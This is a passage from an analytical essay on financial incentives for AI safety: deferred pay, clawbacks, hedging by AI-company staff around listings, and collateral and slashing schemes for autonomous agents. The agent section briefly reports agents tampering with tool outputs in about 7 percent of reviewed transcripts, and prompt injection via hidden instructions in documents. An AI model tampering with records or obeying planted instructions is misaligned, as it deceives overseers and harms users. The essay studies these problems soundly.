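The regulators chose four years partly because banks had discovered 70 percent of the bad outcomes of recent risk-taking within that time. Banks had discovered less than half within three years, so more than half came to light when no more than £117,000 of this bonus would still be unvested under the new minimum. The true delay may be longer, because the figures can't include failures that nobody has found yet.

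A manager who stays at the bank is more exposed than the table suggests. If the bonus were the same every year, the manager would always have at least £702,000 unvested across several awards, and the bank could cut any of them. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes this power and also expects banks to freeze vesting during an investigation. If the manager leaves, the unvested amount shrinks each year.

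A separate British rule does extend past retirement. If a large bank gives an employee a discretionary pension benefit, it must pay the benefit in shares or similar instruments at retirement, and the employee must keep them for another five years. The rule exempts people whose total pay and bonus are both fairly low. An AI company could apply the same design to leaders who approve major releases and ban them from hedging until the holding period ends.

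### Clawbacks and indemnity

A clawback can recover pay after it has vested. In the United States, SEC Rule 10D-1, adopted in 2022, requires stock exchanges to make listed companies have a clawback policy. A company that has to correct significant errors in its accounts must recover the excess part of any bonus that was based on the wrong figures. The rule covers current and former executive officers and pay they received in the three financial years before the correction became necessary. It applies even if the executive did nothing wrong. Exchanges must delist companies that don't comply.

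Suppose an executive received a $3 million bonus based on profit, but the corrected profit would have justified only $2 million. The company must recover the extra $1 million. The rule also forbids the company to give the executive that money back in another form or to pay for insurance against the loss. Otherwise, shareholders would bear the cost of the clawback instead of the executive. Executives may still buy such insurance with their own money, whereas British bank staff must promise not to use it to undermine their pay arrangements.

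Rule 10D-1 would rarely apply to an AI accident, because a company can release a dangerous system and still keep accurate accounts. The rule also excludes salaries, shares that vest only with time, and bonuses based on non-financial measures, such as the incident rates Transocean used.

The British trigger is closer to what a safety clawback would need. Banks must make all reasonable efforts to recover bonuses if there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, or if the business suffers a material failure of risk management. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, they must consider how close the employee was to the failure and how much responsibility the employee had. For senior staff above the pay threshold, the clawback period lasts at least seven years from the award, and an investigation can extend it to ten for those in the most senior posts. The period continues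 after the employee leaves, but money already spent is still hard to recover.

### How much the rules have achieved

Nearly all large American companies now ban their top executives from hedging, and reported hedges are rare. The bans may have had little to do with this, because reported hedging was already rare in 2000, when Schizer found few contractual limits on it.

A better test would follow companies before and after they adopted a ban and count the hedges their insiders reported. Because hedges are rare, researchers could detect a complete stop within a few years but would probably miss a small decline. They would also miss insiders who broke the ban and hid it. Ordinary employees don't report their hedges, so testing a ban's effect on them would require data from brokers or employers.

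Lockups probably work best in practice, at least against sales, because they are short, they cover almost everyone, and the company can tell the firm that keeps its share register to block transfers. A cash-settled swap would not appear on the register, but few dealers can write a large hedge on newly listed shares, and some of those will be underwriters of the same listing, with a reason to refuse.

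The bank rules are the most closely supervised. Banks have to explain their pay policies to the regulator, and senior managers are personally accountable for how they run their departments. But these are signs only of formal compliance. The analysis behind the 2025 reform measured how long failures took to surface, not whether staff hedged or whether deferred pay had made them more careful. Rule 10D-1 has applied only since late 2023, so it is too early to tell whether it changes how executives behave.

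Hedging bans are probably most effective against contracts that require a bank's help, because a bank has a reputation to protect and lawyers who ask about restrictions. An employee can short an index fund from home in a few minutes, so bans are least effective against that kind of hedge.

### What bans cost

People who can't hedge usually want more pay. Governance Intelligence gives the example of a chief executive who values $1.2 million of risky options the same as $1 million in cash. If the executive hedges the options immediately, shareholders have paid nearly $200,000 extra for an incentive that no longer exists. A hedging ban preserves the incentive, but the company still pays the extra amount.

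A company that paid 1,000 employees on these terms would spend $200 million a year on the premium. If only 50 of them could do much to prevent an accident, the company could limit the ban to those 50 and spend $10 million a year, paying the other 950 in cash or letting them hedge.

*Corporate Hedging and the Design of Incentive-Compensation Contracts* (2016) offers some evidence that executives demand extra pay for bearing risk. It studied companies whose results depended on the weather. After exchanges introduced contracts that let companies hedge this risk, chief executives of the most exposed companies received less pay, which the paper attributes to a smaller risk premium. They also received smaller equity incentives, although the simple model of effort and luck predicts larger ones when luck matters less. The companies made these hedges, rather than the executives, so the result doesn't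 show how much a ban on personal hedging would cost.

British banks also objected to waiting periods. Five of the 20 responses to the regulators' consultation opposed keeping the retention period for shares paid upfront, arguing that it hurt employees' cash flow and made banks less competitive. Banks have an interest in looser rules, but the regulators also wanted to bring Britain's rules closer to those of other countries. An AI company with strict rules would face similar pressure if its rivals let staff sell and hedge freely.

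A ban on hedging may also leave executives too timid about risky projects, and in a close race it stops founders from reducing their reward for speed. If executives and founders can still sell shares, some will sell those they would otherwise have hedged. Their stakes will then be no larger than if they had hedged, but outsiders will at least be able to see that the stakes have shrunk.

Restrictions that end when people resign give them a reason to leave. An executive with $50 million of shares might quit a year early to diversify. The company can prevent this by extending the restrictions beyond the job, but then it may penalise people who leave for good reasons. An engineer who resigned over safety and had to keep the shares would lose money by warning the public, as would an evaluator paid in shares.

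British bank rules suggest a way to avoid this. When a banker takes a senior public job, unvested shares in the old bank could create a conflict of interest. In wholly exceptional cases, the Prudential Regulation Authority may let the bank replace them with a claim to cash that keeps the same waiting period and clawback terms. An AI company could offer departing safety staff the same exchange. They would still lose money for their own past misconduct, but not for criticising the company.

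## What insiders at AI companies can sell, hedge or bet against

Staff at AI companies used to have little choice about their stakes, because shares in a private company are hard to sell and harder to hedge. By December 2026, many had several ways to reduce those stakes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had just listed on Nasdaq. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had listed earlier. OpenAI was still private, but its staff had sold billions of dollars of shares to investors. The sales are fairly well documented, but most evidence about hedges comes from what financial advisers have told reporters.

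### Sales before a listing

Private companies often organise tender offers, in which staff can sell their shares to investors. In OpenAI's tender of October 2025, more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of just under $11 million each. Nobody could sell more than $30 million. Anthropic held a tender in 2026, and by one estimate such sales total about $14 billion.

Tech Brew says it is unusual for Silicon Valley employees to cash in so much before their company goes public, and suggests two motives. One is the dot-com crash, in which many employees who had been forced to wait to sell lost most of their paper fortunes. The other is some AI workers' fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass" if AI replaces their jobs. Selling makes little sense as protection against the second risk, since AI shares would probably do well if AI replaced most workers.

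The $30 million cap preserves the largest stakes but lets smaller ones disappear. Someone with $30 million of vested shares could sell all of them. The founder in the earlier examples, with $100 million, would still hold $70 million, and the extra testing that costs $1 million would still be worth $1.05 million to the founder. Preserving only the largest stakes makes sense if senior people decide what to release, but a researcher who joined recently may be just as likely to catch a dangerous flaw.

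A tender is also harder for outsiders to see than a sale by an executive of a listed company. The company knows who sold and how much, while the public learns at most the total. Outsiders may still believe a researcher is heavily invested long after the researcher has sold, the same mistake a secret hedge causes.

### Anthropic's staged lockup

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83, as Anthropic (2026) announced the day before. Existing holders supplied only 23.6 million shares, worth about $2 billion, of the 980 million in the initial offering. Staff could sell much more once trading began, because they were allowed to sell a tenth of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), those who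 could sell were current and former employees and consultants, along with non-founder directors and officers.

The later release dates come from the final prospectus, as reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The values in the table use the offer price.

| Date | Shares that come free | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million | $26 billion |
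| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million | $25 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $25 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | $141 billion |
| In stages after later results | The rest | About $1 trillion |

The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, more than the 13.4 billion outstanding, because they include shares that people may still receive from options, stock units and convertible notes. Only about a tenth of the total will have been released by early February. The releases from December onwards include non-voting shares, most of which belong to business partners, so only some of the shares released will belong to staff.

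Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion of equity at the listing (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones. An employee with the average holding could have sold about $4.4 million on the first day.

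These sums greatly strengthen the case for paying evaluators in cash. The evaluator in the earlier example had $2 million of shares, would lose $200,000 by giving a warning, and would pay $4 million to prevent an accident. With $44 million of shares, the same evaluator would lose $4.4 million by giving the warning. If the evaluator cared only about money and the accident, they would keep quiet even when certain that a warning would prevent the accident.

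Even staff who trust their employer completely have good reason to sell, because its shares can lose much of their value quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30. If the $232 billion figure uses the offer price, the average employee held about 530,000 shares and lost some $12 million on paper in those two days. Staff at the chip maker Cerebras who kept their shares after its listing also suffered a sharp fall, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. In Greenberg (2026), *Advisors tell AI equity holders*, the wealth manager Cameron Rogers cites a J.P. Morgan study of companies whose shares fell at least 70 percent from their peak and never recovered. More than half had been profitable at the peak.

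### SpaceX and OpenAI

Anthropic's arrangements differ from those at SpaceX. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic might let existing holders sell in the offering itself and might set longer lockups than usual. Anthropic did both, and its lockup releases shares over about a year instead of the usual 180 days.

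For AI accidents, what the shares represent matters more than when staff can sell them. An xAI engineer's shares are in SpaceX, which also launches rockets and runs a satellite network. If AI makes up a fifth of SpaceX's value and an accident halves the value of that part, the share price falls by 10 percent, and an engineer with $10 million of shares loses $1 million. An engineer with the same holding in a company that makes only AI would lose $5 million. The xAI engineer hasn't hedged anything, but SpaceX's other businesses have much the same effect as a hedge. Google's AI researchers are in a similar position.

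OpenAI's staff hold the shares most purely tied to AI and have the least freedom to sell them. Tech Brew puts the company's value at around $852 billion. Until OpenAI goes public, its staff can sell only when the company arranges or permits it, and banks will find the shares hard to price or borrow.

### Hedging around a lockup

If Anthropic's lockup agreements follow the standard wording, they bar hedging as well as selling. Both bans would end in stages as shares are released from the lockup. After that, the company's insider trading policy, which it must file with its annual report, would determine whether staff may hedge.

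A rule about how staff sell shares could also protect their stakes. In July 2026, Reuters relayed a report that Anthropic was considering requiring all employees to sell through preset trading plans, which companies normally use only for top executives and some finance and legal staff. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* explains that these plans let staff trade outside the usual windows around earnings reports but give them less control over the timing and size of sales.

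The company's reported aim was to avoid insider trading, but preset plans would also help safety. An employee who discovered a serious flaw could not rush to sell, so they would still have a stake when it matters most. The SEC rule behind these plans also does not protect a seller who hedges the same shares. However, that protection is only a defence against a charge of insider trading, so the rule does not ban hedging. An employee could also sell according to the plan while shorting a rival or an AI index.

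Advisers encourage people to act before any of these restrictions apply. Rogers wants clients to agree in advance on "a 10b5-1, staged selling, or other hedging" (10b5-1 is the SEC rule on preset trading plans). She also recommends moving shares that cost very little into a trust before a listing. The usual reason is tax, but an officer's shares in an independent trust can also fall outside the rules on reporting hedges.

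### What advisers say about forwards

Advisers mention prepaid variable forwards more often than any other hedge. In WIRED's *Silicon Valley’s Elite Financial Advisers Say This Era of Wealth Is Different*, Ashley Velategui of Bernstein Private Wealth Management says forwards come up most often among several ways for tech clients to spend money without selling shares. In The News International's *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (2026), Nicholas Garcia, an adviser at Compound Planning whose clients include staff at leading AI companies, says many clients use forwards along with other ways of reducing tax.

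Neither report shows that anyone has signed a forward on shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Velategui named no companies, and both reports describe the contracts as a way to manage tax. When the reports appeared, neither company was publicly traded, so a bank would have struggled to borrow shares to offset its risk. The clients may have used forwards on other shares they owned, or may have been planning ahead for a listing. Advisers also earn fees from complicated arrangements, so they have some reason to make them sound popular.

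A forward with a floor at the current price protects an employee financially against an accident just as well if they sign it to defer taxes as if they sign it out of fear. Other methods on Velategui's list are less of a concern. A short box spread, for example, combines four options into what is effectively a fixed-rate loan. Like an ordinary loan against a brokerage account, it raises cash but leaves the borrower exposed to a fall in the share price.

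Many AI staff apparently don't want to hedge. Garcia considers only about 5 percent of clients true panic sellers and says that a much larger group plans to sell when the shares reach certain prices. At another firm, Tidemark Financial Partners, roughly half the clients want less exposure to technology, and the other half hope to buy more if prices crash. Similarly, American executives have more often borrowed to buy their own company's stock than hedged it.

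Once ordinary Anthropic staff are free to sell their shares, put options will probably become their easiest hedge, if the company allows them, because anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. They may be expensive. The three-month put in the earlier example cost about $3.30 per $100 of shares at a volatility of 40 percent. If a newly listed AI company's shares have a volatility of 60 percent, the same put costs about $6.60. An employee who renewed it every three months would spend about a quarter of the shares' value each year.

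### Tokens, perpetual contracts and prediction markets

Some traders have tried to invest in Anthropic without waiting for it to go public. One way to invest in a private company is to buy tokens, which are digital claims that an intermediary issues against shares it owns or expects to obtain. In principle, an employee could hedge by selling the intermediary an interest in their shares. Anthropic warned in 2026 that any transfer of its stock, or of an interest in its stock, is void without the company's approval. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, repeated the warning to its users. Such a warning can discourage sales even if nobody identifies the sellers, because buyers who might end up owning nothing will offer very little.

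The notice is much less useful against perpetual contracts. These involve only the two traders and the exchange, so the company has no transfer to refuse. According to Dina, on the morning of the listing they implied a price about 25 percent above the offer price, or roughly $104.

Suppose an Anthropic employee with 100,000 locked shares had shorted contracts on 50,000 shares at that price, and the contracts then tracked the share price. When the shares opened at $111.50, the short position would have been down about $390,000. By the next day's close, it would have been up about $770,000, enough to cover half of the loss on the locked shares since the contract was opened. But the employee could not have pledged locked shares as collateral. If the employee had lacked the cash to cover the loss at the opening, the exchange would have closed the position, leaving the locked shares unhedged when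 the price fell. A perpetual contract is therefore most useful to people who have already sold some shares and have cash to spare.

Prediction markets, where people bet on whether an event will happen, also covered Anthropic before it listed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used them to estimate that the company's value fell about 4 percent on news of its third-quarter revenue. When Intelligize wrote about Polymarket, a $1 bet there that Anthropic would list by the end of 2026 stood to win 71 cents, which implies a chance of about 58 percent. An employee counting on a listing could have bet $100,000 against it and received about $240,000 if the company had stayed private.

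That would barely matter to someone with $44 million of shares. Small bets on unlikely events are more worrying. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a lab withdraws its new model within three months, and costs 4 cents. An engineer with $1 million of the lab's shares spends $40,000 on a million contracts, assuming enough people will sell them. If a serious flaw forces a withdrawal and halves the share price, the engineer loses $500,000 on the shares and makes $960,000 on the bet. Overall, the engineer gains $460,000 from a failure they might have been able to prevent.

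A short position pays in proportion to the fall in the share price, whereas a bet can pay a large sum for one particular event, which an insider may be able to cause or allow to happen. Some companies now sensibly forbid staff to bet on their employer. A ban worded that way would still allow bets on a rival's next release or on whether the government will restrict AI development, and either could pay out after an accident at the employee's own lab. Companies will also find it hard to detect bets on markets that don't check their customers' identities.

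### Shares in rivals and suppliers

The News International mentions clients who sold shares in their employer and put the money into commercial property or municipal bonds, and others who bought shares in Nebius and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power for AI. An adviser might call those share purchases poor diversification, because a collapse in AI spending would hurt both the employer and its suppliers.

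It may be one of the better choices for safety. Suppose the founder in the earlier race example sells $60 million of the $100 million holding and either keeps the cash or buys shares in AI suppliers. Suppose also that an accident would cut the suppliers' share prices by 20 percent, while a delay for testing wouldn't affect them.

| What the founder holds | Cost of the delay | Value of the added safety | Net cost of testing |
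|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million in own company | $5 million | $1.5 million | $3.5 million |
| $40 million in own company, $60 million in cash | $2 million | $0.6 million | $1.4 million |
| $40 million in own company, $60 million in suppliers | $2 million | $0.96 million | $1.04 million |

Owning suppliers has the opposite effect to shorting an AI index. The founder has less to gain from beating rivals but still loses heavily in an accident that frightens investors away from the whole industry. This result depends on the suppliers losing value. If the accident instead sent customers to another lab that rented its computers from CoreWeave, the founder might gain.

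Shares in rival labs are less helpful, since a rival may profit from an accident or a delay. Someone who left OpenAI for Anthropic with $20 million of OpenAI shares could have a larger financial interest in OpenAI's success than in Anthropic's.

### The founders' pledge

Control of Anthropic is almost entirely separate from financial exposure to it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters but no economic rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, holds another class of shares that lets it choose a majority of the board and also carries no economic rights. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company largely as they wish and notes that they can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

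The founders' financial stakes therefore come from their ordinary shares, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Fortune reported in October 2026 that they can give it away without losing their special vote. The pledge is closer to an 80 percent tax than to a hedge, because it reduces the founder's gains and losses by the same fraction and pays nothing when the shares fall.

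Its effect on a founder's decisions depends on how much the founder cares about the money after it goes to charity. Suppose a founder with $100 million of shares values a dollar for the chosen charities at w dollars of personal wealth. Until the charities receive and sell the shares, the founder's effective exposure, in millions of dollars, is

20 + 80w

The table applies this to the two earlier testing decisions, one at a fixed cost of $1 million and one in a close race, where the founder would give up $2 million for other people's sake.

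| Value of a charitable dollar, w | Effective exposure | Tests at a cost of $1 million? | Tests in a close race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | $60 million | No | No |
| 1 | $100 million | Yes | No |

A founder who considers the pledged money gone behaves like someone who has sold 80 percent of their shares, with less incentive to pay for ordinary precautions but also less temptation to rush. A founder who cares as much about the charities as about personal wealth has the same incentives as before the pledge. A founder who values charitable money about half as much as their own skips the tests both in ordinary conditions and in a race, because the pledge leaves them with too little at stake to pay for ordinary precautions but still enough to keep them from slowing down in a race.

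People who believe their donations will do enormous good might value a dollar they donate more than a dollar they keep, so a pledge would give them more at stake. They would be more careful about accidents that could wipe out the gift, but also more reluctant to lose money by waiting in a close race. Choosing who receives the money also brings influence, which could matter to founders who care little about being richer.

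Once a charity has sold the shares and invested elsewhere, an accident at Anthropic no longer affects its money, and the founder's exposure falls to $20 million whatever the value of w. Before the sale, a founder could also hedge the pledged shares to protect the charities. That hedge would reduce the founder's exposure to an accident just as a selfish one would, even though the motive is generous.

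### Trustees without shares

The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's board cannot hold its stock directly, and the company describes them as "financially disinterested". Like an evaluator on a cash salary, they lose no money if they delay a release or if an accident halves the share price. Any pressure on them to be careful has to come from their reputations and their beliefs about AI.

The word "directly" allows some indirect exposure. Suppose a trustee owns $2 million of shares in Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and Anthropic accounts for 6 percent of Amazon's value. If Anthropic's share price halved, the trustee would lose $60,000, which would not worry most people with $2 million of shares in one company. Shares in a rival lab would be a bigger problem because they could gain from an accident at Anthropic. A rule about holding Anthropic's own stock does not by itself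 exclude those shares or a bet against Anthropic. A trustee's net exposure is zero only if other rules, or the trustee's own scruples, exclude these positions too.

### Investors with more than one lab

Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic and Google about 14 percent, according to Dina. Both also develop their own AI models. Google's share was worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so an accident that halved Anthropic's value would cost Google about $75 billion. Some of Anthropic's customers would probably switch to Google. If Google's parent company were worth $4 trillion, a gain of just under 2 percent in the value of its other businesses would cancel the loss. An accident that damaged the whole industry would hurt both Google's stake in Anthropic and its own AI business.

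Investors who own several labs could in theory slow a race. Suppose a delay moves x dollars of value from one lab to another, and an investor owns a fraction a of the lab that waits and b of the lab that gains. The delay costs the investor

(a − b)x

An investor with equal shares in both labs loses nothing from the delay, and so has no financial reason to oppose it. Google owns all of its own lab and 14 percent of Anthropic. If Google waited and lost $50 billion of business to Anthropic, it would get $7 billion of that back through its shares. This reduces Google's loss from waiting by 14 percent, which is unlikely to change many decisions. If Anthropic waited and Google gained the $50 billion, Google would still be $43 billion better off after the $7 billion loss on its shares. Google therefore has a strong financial reason to favour careful testing at Anthropic, and its shares only slightly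 weaken its reason to hurry at its own lab.

Now that Anthropic and SpaceX have listed, large diversified funds come closer to equal ownership, and they would lose on every holding in an industry-wide accident. But they have little say at Anthropic, where the founders hold a single share that lets them outvote everyone else on most matters. Business partners such as Amazon and Google may have even fewer votes, because such partners are the main holders of the non-voting shares, which make up about 42 percent of shares outstanding. They may have more influence as suppliers of computing power, which gives them a separate reason to want faster growth.

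### What outsiders can find out

Listing makes some positions public, but mainly those of a few senior people.

| Person | Sales of the company's shares | Hedges on those shares | Bets on rivals or AI indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director or senior officer of Anthropic or SpaceX | Public | Public | Mostly private |
| Other employee of Anthropic or SpaceX | Private | Private | Private |
| Anyone at OpenAI | Private | Private | Private |

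On Anthropic's first day of trading, for example, directors and officers had to report any sales, but other staff did not. MarketWatch points out that the day's volume of 857 million shares doesn't show how many of the 315 million newly freed shares those staff sold. They could have sold anywhere from almost none to all of them.

The uncertainty about hedges is much larger. The prospectus set an upper limit on first-day sales, but no such limit exists for perpetual contracts, bets or shares in rivals, and advisers' remarks don't reliably show how many AI staff hold them. Companies could learn much more by requiring staff to use approved brokers and declare their other holdings, but they would normally keep the results private. If thirty of Anthropic's directors and officers have to report their trades, outsiders can follow the trades of fewer than one in a hundred of the people who work there.

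## Autonomous agents that post collateral

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, now make payments, edit databases and send messages for many organisations. A customer whose data an agent destroys may receive little compensation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the business terms OpenAI and Anthropic issued in 2025 cap their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Several researchers have therefore proposed that an agent, or whoever runs it, should deposit collateral and lose it automatically if somebody proves misconduct. This automatic confiscation, known as slashing, comes from blockchains, public records of transactions that many computers maintain together.

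*Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) is an early sketch of how agents could post collateral. A trading program would lock up a digital token certifying that it follows market rules, and would lose part of the token if it manipulated prices. A panel of people would review contested cases. Chaffer describes the idea as purely theoretical, but researchers have since built working versions.

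### From deposit to confiscation

In Hua and colleagues' system, a company might promise that its email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. It registers the promise in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out money under fixed rules. In their example, the company deposits 1 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and the user receives 0.1 ETH for each proven breach. The company can't change the promise afterwards.

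While the assistant works, other software records every action it takes with a tool, including every email it sends. The company keeps the full record, which may contain private data. After each entry, the user receives a signed digital fingerprint of the record so far, and some of these fingerprints also go on the blockchain. If anyone later alters the record, it will no longer match the fingerprints. This guards against tampering by the agent as well as the company. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR, which found that agents had altered what their tools reported in about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed.

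A user who notices a breach files a challenge and posts a bond. The company then has three days to send the record to an independent verifier, which runs a fixed test on it. If the test finds a breach, or the company can't produce a matching record, the contract pays the user and returns the bond. Otherwise the company keeps the bond.

On three sets of test tasks, the system caught at least one breach in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained any. The figure rose to 79.8 percent when the agent's software recorded permissions and other key facts in a structured form. The false-positive rate, about 7 percent, affects how large the bond must be. At a rate of 7.4 percent, a user could profit by challenging every clean session unless the bond exceeds about 8 percent of the payout.

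Users can also try to trick the agent into a breach, for instance by hiding instructions in a document. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should follow its rules whatever a user gives it, but the arrangement gives users a financial interest in the agent's failure.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) covers damage that can be repaired at a limited cost. If an agent deletes too much of a database, the system first restores a backup, then uses the deposit to compensate only for what is still missing. The claimant posts a bond, and anyone can dispute the claim during a set period by posting another. When the two bonds are equal and checking costs a tenth of a bond, disputing a claim is financially worthwhile only for someone at least 55 percent sure that it is false, so small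 claims may go unchecked.

In a simulated database, the system reduced uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. An ordinary escrow account run by a single company did equally well. The blockchain's advantage is that customers don't have to trust that company to pay. The design excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputations, because nobody can repair them or limit their cost in advance. These are some of the worst harms an agent can cause, so this kind of deposit is a remedy for moderate accidents.

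### When a deposit deters misconduct

Let G be the gain from misconduct, q the chance of punishment and S the deposit. Someone who cares only about money, and minds a certain loss no more or less than a risky one with the same average, behaves well if

G < qS

Suppose an agent posts a deposit of 100, would gain 20 from a breach and has an 80 percent chance of losing the deposit if it commits one. The expected penalty is 80, which exceeds the gain, so the deposit deters the breach. The 80 percent figure is close to the better detection rate in the tests by Hua and colleagues, but it is probably optimistic in practice because a user must also notice the breach and file a claim.

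Now let the owner short an amount H of an asset whose price falls by a fraction d after the misconduct. It might be the shares of the company whose database the agent deletes. The condition becomes

G + dH < qS

If the owner shorts 300 and the price falls by a quarter, the short position earns 75. Misconduct then brings in 95 against an expected penalty of 80, so the deposit no longer deters it, even though the full 100 is still in escrow and publicly visible. With the same price fall, any short position above 240 has this effect.

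The short position's payoff also depends on when the price falls. If investors learn of the misconduct only when somebody proves it, the position pays off 80 percent of the time and earns 60 on average. The total gain is then exactly 80, and the owner is indifferent. To profit, the owner would have to short slightly more.

A short position can also backfire. *A Memo on the Proof-of-Stake Mechanism* (Gui, Hortaçsu and Tudón, 2018) discusses someone who attacks Ethereum after betting that its price will fall. Honest users might respond by moving to a copy of the blockchain that leaves out the attacker's coins. With fewer coins in circulation, the price could rise, and the attacker would lose both the deposit and the bet. In the example, a 10 percent rise would cost the owner 30 on the short position. This defence depends on users quickly agreeing what to do, and nothing similar protects the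 shares of a company that has lost its database.

### How large the deposit must be

Ethereum uses such deposits on a large scale. Its validators, who run the computers that approve transactions, lose their deposits if they approve two conflicting versions of the record. In June 2023, validators had deposited about $33 billion to protect some $410 billion of assets, according to *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024). An attack requires a third of the deposits, so attackers would have risked only about $11 billion.

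The deposits can be smaller than the total value on the blockchain because an attacker couldn't steal all of it; honest computers would reject forged transfers. The realistic attack is to undo a genuine payment after receiving something for it elsewhere, such as dollars from an exchange. This works only for a short time, because users soon agree on which version of the record came first. The deposits therefore have to exceed the value of what people hand over outside the blockchain in that period without waiting for confirmation. By the same reasoning, an agent's deposit should match what it could gain before anyone can stop it, which may be much less than the total value of the accounts it can reach. Deb and colleagues also include profits from derivatives in the attacker's gain, as the term dH does.

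They argue that a fall in the value of validators' own coins is a weak substitute for slashing. A successful attack lowers the value of everyone's coins, including those of validators who refuse to take part, so a small bribe may be enough to recruit them. Slashing takes money only from those who broke the rule. Company shares have the same weakness as coins, because an accident costs a careful engineer as much per share as a careless one.

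Most blockchains destroy confiscated deposits, which punishes the attacker but leaves the victims with nothing. Deb and colleagues would let users buy insurance that pays claims from the confiscated deposits. An attacker could buy that insurance too and get the money back, so their system destroys part of every confiscated deposit. In the example with a deposit of 100, an attacker who had bought all the insurance would lose only the destroyed part. Ignoring premiums, that part must exceed 25 to outweigh a gain of 20.

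Hua and colleagues' contract pays the whole penalty to the user, which is fairer to victims but may be easier to abuse. A company could pose as its own customer, breach its promise in sham sessions and collect the payouts. The contract funds claims in the order users file them, so real victims might have to wait because the company had already taken the money back.

### When the punished control the punishment

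A deposit deters only if somebody can take it. On a blockchain, a penalty has no effect until the validators record it. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) show in *Too Late to Slash* that a large enough group of validators can block its own punishment, and that its members may then find an attack worthwhile even if the gain is tiny compared with their deposits. In the deterrence condition, q falls to zero, so a larger S makes no difference.

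Their result doesn't apply to collateral that a bank or court can seize, and they think slashing may still be useful against careless validators. An agent's deposit will usually be on a blockchain that neither the agent nor its owner controls, so the problem arises mainly if agents or their owners help judge cases. Chaffer would have people and AI agents audit behaviour together. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) leaves the judging to people, which seems safer.

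### The vote on a Ukraine minerals deal

The prediction market Polymarket settles its bets through UMA, a system that reports outside events to blockchains. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the outcome stands if nobody disputes it within a set period. About 1.5 percent of proposals lead to a dispute, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Holders of UMA's token vote on disputed proposals, and those who vote incorrectly lose part of their stake. But the vote itself decides which answer counts as correct, so the winning side pays no penalty even if it is wrong about the facts.

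Token holders can also bet on the outcome. UMA's design depends on it costing more to buy enough tokens to control a vote than anyone could gain from doing so. But a buyer still owns the tokens after the vote and loses only what the tokens drop in value. If someone held 5 million tokens worth $1 each and a bad decision lowered the price by 5 percent, they would lose $250,000, which a bet that won $1 million would more than cover.

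In March 2025, traders had about $7 million in a market on whether Donald Trump would secure a minerals agreement with Ukraine by the end of the month. The market settled as "yes" on 25 March, although nobody had confirmed a deal, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*. CryptoSlate also reports an allegation by Wu Blockchain, a crypto news outlet, that one person used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes. Blockchain data in Cryptonewz (2025) show that one account, BornTooLate.eth, held about 1.3 million tokens and voted "yes". Both figures could be right if the other wallets held the remaining tokens, but it is only alleged that one person owned all three.

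Polymarket admitted that the market had settled too soon. It denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds, Cryptonewz reported. Polymarket called the episode an "unprecedented" governance attack, according to the title of a news report cited in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), but UMA's supporters denied that it was an attack. Nobody appears to have made a large profit, according to Boorghani's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*. The case is therefore good evidence that a few large holders can sway a verdict, but not that a voter used a bet to cancel the risk to their tokens.

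UMA has since introduced a version that can restrict who may propose an outcome, as *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) explains. Token holders still decide disputes, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026). Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that in December 2025 they voted on a $59 million market about whether Polymarket itself had launched its American platform.

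This matters for AI agents because Bindschaedler and colleagues send the clearest claims to UMA. An agent's owner who held enough UMA tokens could help decide by vote whether the agent had misbehaved. In the example with a deposit of 100 and a gain of 20, the deposit stops deterring misbehavior once such votes lower the chance of punishment to 20 percent.

### Several identities

An owner can spread a deposit across several accounts and misbehave through only one. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who has 200 ETH but needs only 100 for an attack. If the rule confiscates everything in an account used in an attack, the attacker can put 100 ETH in each of two accounts, attack from one, and lose only half the money.

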